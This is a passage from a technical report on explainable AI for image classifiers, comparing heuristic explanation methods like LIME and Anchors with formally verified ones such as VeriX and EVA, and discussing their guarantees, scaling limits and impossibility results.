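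The probabilistic version also makes the simple removal procedure unreliable. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with the function "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃", whose output is true when all three inputs are true. With no inputs fixed, the output is true with probability 0.625, but fixing x₃ alone as true lowers this to 0.25. For δ = 0.6, trying to remove x₁, x₂ and x₃ once each in that order leaves x₁ and x₂ in the set, although the empty set qualifies.

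*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) treats the problem as a trade-off between the size of the set (the rate) and the average change in the output when the other inputs are random (the distortion). For yes-or-no outputs, a set is δ-relevant exactly when its distortion is at most (1 − δ)/2, so δ = 0.9 allows a distortion of up to 0.05. Because the exact problem is so hard, the framework solves a relaxed version heuristically. The result resembles a preservation mask with random content in place of blur, but the method does not prove that the set is sufficient or the smallest.

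### How often heuristic explanations turn out to be wrong

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, tested heuristic explanations against exact ones. They used *boosted trees*, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on five tables of data about people and loans. They did not test images or neural networks. They wrote each model as a set of logical constraints and used a solver to look for any possible input that matched an explanation but received a different prediction.

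The tests covered two methods, LIME and Anchors. Anchors, the later method, looks for a few features that are almost always enough for the model to make the same prediction. In a small example about animals, it explained the prediction "reptile" for a pit viper by its lack of hair, milk, teeth and fins. But a toad also lacks all four, and the model classified it as an amphibian.

| Data set | LIME explanations that fail for some input | Anchors explanations that fail for some input |
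|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Compas (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German (credit) | 85.3% | 99.7% |

Anchors' explanations failed mostly because they were too short. On the German credit data, a minimal sufficient explanation needed 9 of the 21 features on average, while Anchors gave 2.2. On the lending data, a minimal sufficient explanation needed only 1.4, and Anchors was nearly always right.

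The failure rates are a harsh measure of LIME, which estimates weights and is not meant to show that its top features suffice for the prediction. An Anchors explanation is meant to hold only with high probability, so one rare exception does not contradict it. Some of the solver's counterexamples may also be combinations of features that no real person has, although the toad is an ordinary animal from the data set.

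Bassan and colleagues later made a similar check on neural networks, using handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). They tested whether small changes to the pixels outside the explanation could alter the class. Anchors' explanations were sufficient for 25 percent of the digits, 3 percent of the photographs and 17 percent of the traffic signs. For SIS, another sampling method, the figures were 22, 0 and 6 percent. SIS was also slower on the digits, taking 323 seconds per image, compared with 122 for Bassan and colleagues' own method, which guarantees sufficiency.

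### Proving it for a neural network

To prove that a subset is sufficient, a program called a *verifier* calculates what a network could output for a whole range of images at once. This can be done by hand for the nine-pixel network from the start of the report. Suppose every pixel may change by up to 0.1. In the lower left window, the two bright pixels are at least 0.9 and the two dark ones at most 0.1, so the response is at least 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. The logit for "no edge" is always 0, so the network predicts "edge" for all of these infinitely many images, and the minimal sufficient subset is empty.

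If pixels can take any value from 0 to 1, fixing any three of the four in that window keeps its response at 1 or more. With only two fixed, the logit for "edge" can fall to 0, which is a tie. Any three of the four therefore form a minimal sufficient subset.

In deeper networks, such ranges can become too wide. If two units respond identically to one pixel and the next layer subtracts one unit's output from the other's, the true result is always 0. A calculation that treats the units separately might give a range from −1 to 1. A *complete* verifier keeps searching until it can prove or disprove the claim, while a faster, incomplete one sometimes returns "unknown".

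*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses a verifier in the removal procedure. The method goes through the pixels from least to most sensitive, measuring sensitivity by changing one pixel at a time, much like occlusion. For each pixel, the verifier checks whether changes to it and to all the pixels already removed could alter the class. If they could, the pixel stays in the explanation, and the verifier supplies an altered image that shows how. The pixel also stays if the verifier returns "unknown", so the explanation may be larger than necessary but is still sufficient.

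The order affects only which sufficient subset VeriX finds, so a heuristic can choose it without weakening the proof. With the heuristic order, explanations for handwritten digits contained an average of 181 of the 784 pixels, compared with 294 for a random order.

| Images | Network | Largest change to a pixel | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 28 × 28 | Small, fully connected | 5% | 3 minutes |
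| Digits, 28 × 28 | Convolutional | 3% | 83 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 32 × 32 | Convolutional | 0.5% | 14 minutes |
| Traffic signs, 32 × 32 | Another convolutional network | 3% | 3.6 hours |

With an incomplete verifier, Wu and colleagues also explained a traffic-sign network with about 106,000 ReLUs, in about 2.4 hours per image.

*EVA*, the method of Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis*, uses verified bounds to make an ordinary attribution map. It starts from the largest lead that any other class could gain over the predicted class if all pixels may change. It then keeps one region fixed and calculates that lead again:

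importance of region u = bound with everything free − bound with u fixed

Fel and colleagues tested EVA on MNIST and CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 0.5 per pixel and scoring the cells of a 12 by 12 grid. EVA made 500 maps in 1.3 seconds for MNIST and 12.7 seconds for CIFAR-10, which is far faster than VeriX.

EVA also guarantees less. If a bound is zero or below, no allowed change can alter the class. But an importance is the difference between two upper bounds, and that difference can be much larger or smaller than the true one. Suppose the true leads are 2 with everything free and 1 with the dog's head fixed, so the head's importance should be 1. Valid bounds of 4 and 1.5 would give it 2.5, while equally valid bounds of 2.2 and 2 would give it 0.2. The looseness seems to matter in practice, because the area under the deletion curve on the digits improved from 0.148 to 0.089 when Fel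 and colleagues replaced their loosest bounds with their tightest.

On ImageNet, EVA loses its guarantee. It runs VGG-16 on randomly altered images, records the range of each activation in the next-to-last layer, and calculates proper bounds only from there on. Random images rarely produce the extremes, so the recorded ranges are too narrow. Each map takes about 65 seconds, compared with 12 for RISE in the same test. As with RISE, the map depends on which images the method drew.

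### How far proofs have scaled

VeriX needs at least one verification per pixel (*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, 2025). If each verification took one second, a 224 by 224 image would take about 14 hours, and a large network would take much longer. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced VeriX+, which produces smaller explanations in less time.

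Bassan and colleagues speed up each verification by merging neurons that behave alike, which shrinks the network, and they keep track of the largest error this could cause. If a set of pixels is sufficient for the small network, it is provably sufficient for the original too. If it is not, the verifier looks for an altered image that changes the small network's answer, and the original network classifies that image. If the original's answer changes as well, the pixel being tested must stay in the set. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, so the method splits some neurons again and repeats the check.

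| Images | Original network | With merged neurons |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 seconds | 122 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GTSRB | 6.5 hours | 2.8 hours |

This gain is useful, but the method roughly halves the time at best, and the images are still tiny. Every set it produces along the way is already sufficient, so a user can stop early. After 100 seconds on the digits, the method had reduced the explanation to 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the standard procedure.

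*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses work from earlier verifications and scales to networks with tens of millions of parameters, taking about an hour per image. Those networks were trained to be easy to verify, so the result does not carry over to an ordinary classifier of the same size. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) present *FAME*, which discards many irrelevant pixels without testing them in a fixed order. They call it the first such method to scale to large networks while reducing the size of explanations, and report that it produces smaller explanations than VeriX+ in less time on medium to large networks.

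"Large" is relative here, since *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) still says that verification doesn't scale to state-of-the-art models. It avoids this problem by explaining networks that add up a separate small function of each input, which take much less computation to verify. If the inputs are single pixels, such a network can detect a step from dark to bright at one fixed place, but it can't detect a step from bright to dark there as well, because each pixel's contribution doesn't depend on its neighbour.

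*Randomised smoothing* runs a model on many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers, without using the network's internals. Statistics then give a limit on how much a small change to the image could affect the combined answer. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* applies this to attribution maps, to certify that a pixel marked as important stays marked when the image changes slightly. This guarantees stability but not sufficiency, since a method that marked the centre of every image would be perfectly stable while ignoring the network.

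### Does the guarantee cover the right changes?

Wu and colleagues criticize earlier formal methods for allowing every possible input, which they call neither necessary nor realistic. Their own limit on changes, ε, creates a different problem, because a change of 5 percent barely dims a pixel, while occlusion hides it completely.

In the two-patch network, suppose that both patches can be partly dimmed and that the network predicts the class if its score is at least 0.5. The minimal sufficient subset then depends on ε:

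| Largest dimming of a patch | If either suffices | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 40% | Nothing | A or B |
| 100% | A or B | A and B |

At a limit of 20 percent, both explanations are empty, although the networks do use the patches. At 40 percent, the network that needs both patches gets the same explanation as the other network gets at 100 percent. Wu and colleagues saw the same effect on a handwritten 0. The explanation contained no pixels when changes were limited to 1 percent, and it grew as they raised the limit. They suggest showing how the explanation grows with ε, which is more informative than any single setting.

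A large ε instead allows strange images. VeriX's explanation of a handwritten 2 includes parts of the black background, because white strokes there could turn the digit into a 0 or a 3. That makes sense for digits, but in a photograph, a patch of sky could be included only because the class changes when the patch contains speckle that no camera would record there. This would be useful to someone worried about deliberate attacks, but probably misleading to someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on snow.

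The guarantee may also not cover a change that matters. Wu and colleagues explained a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from images of 27 by 54 pixels. With a limit of 5 percent, they say the estimate would remain acceptable if the weather changed the brightness. But the proof assumes that the pixels in the explanation stay fixed, so it doesn't cover a cloud that darkens them too.

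But heuristic explanations also fail without artificial noise. Wu and colleagues kept the pixels that Anchors had selected and replaced the rest with parts of other images from the same data set. Only 37 of 100 explanations for digits and 15 of 100 for traffic signs preserved the prediction in all 1,000 replacements per image. These composites are still odd, so a proof that covered only realistic images would be better than either test, but it would require a definition of "realistic" precise enough for a verifier.

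### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems (2024) set a different kind of limit, which applies to attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and a baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two networks are the sums of its scores for each. For rich enough classes of models, including neural networks, such scores can be no better than guessing for answering some questions about how a model behaves. This result is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of it, which says that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

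Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both linear and complete. Occlusion is linear but not complete, because its two importances add up to 0 or 2 in the two-patch networks when the score changes by 1. RISE isn't complete either, and mask searches and the deconvnet don't divide up the score. The theorems therefore don't cover these other methods, but that isn't evidence in their favour.

The two patches show how a complete and linear method can fail. Shapley values give A and B one half each in both versions, so nobody can tell from them whether hiding A alone would change the score. If both versions were equally common, a person relying on Shapley values would be right half the time.
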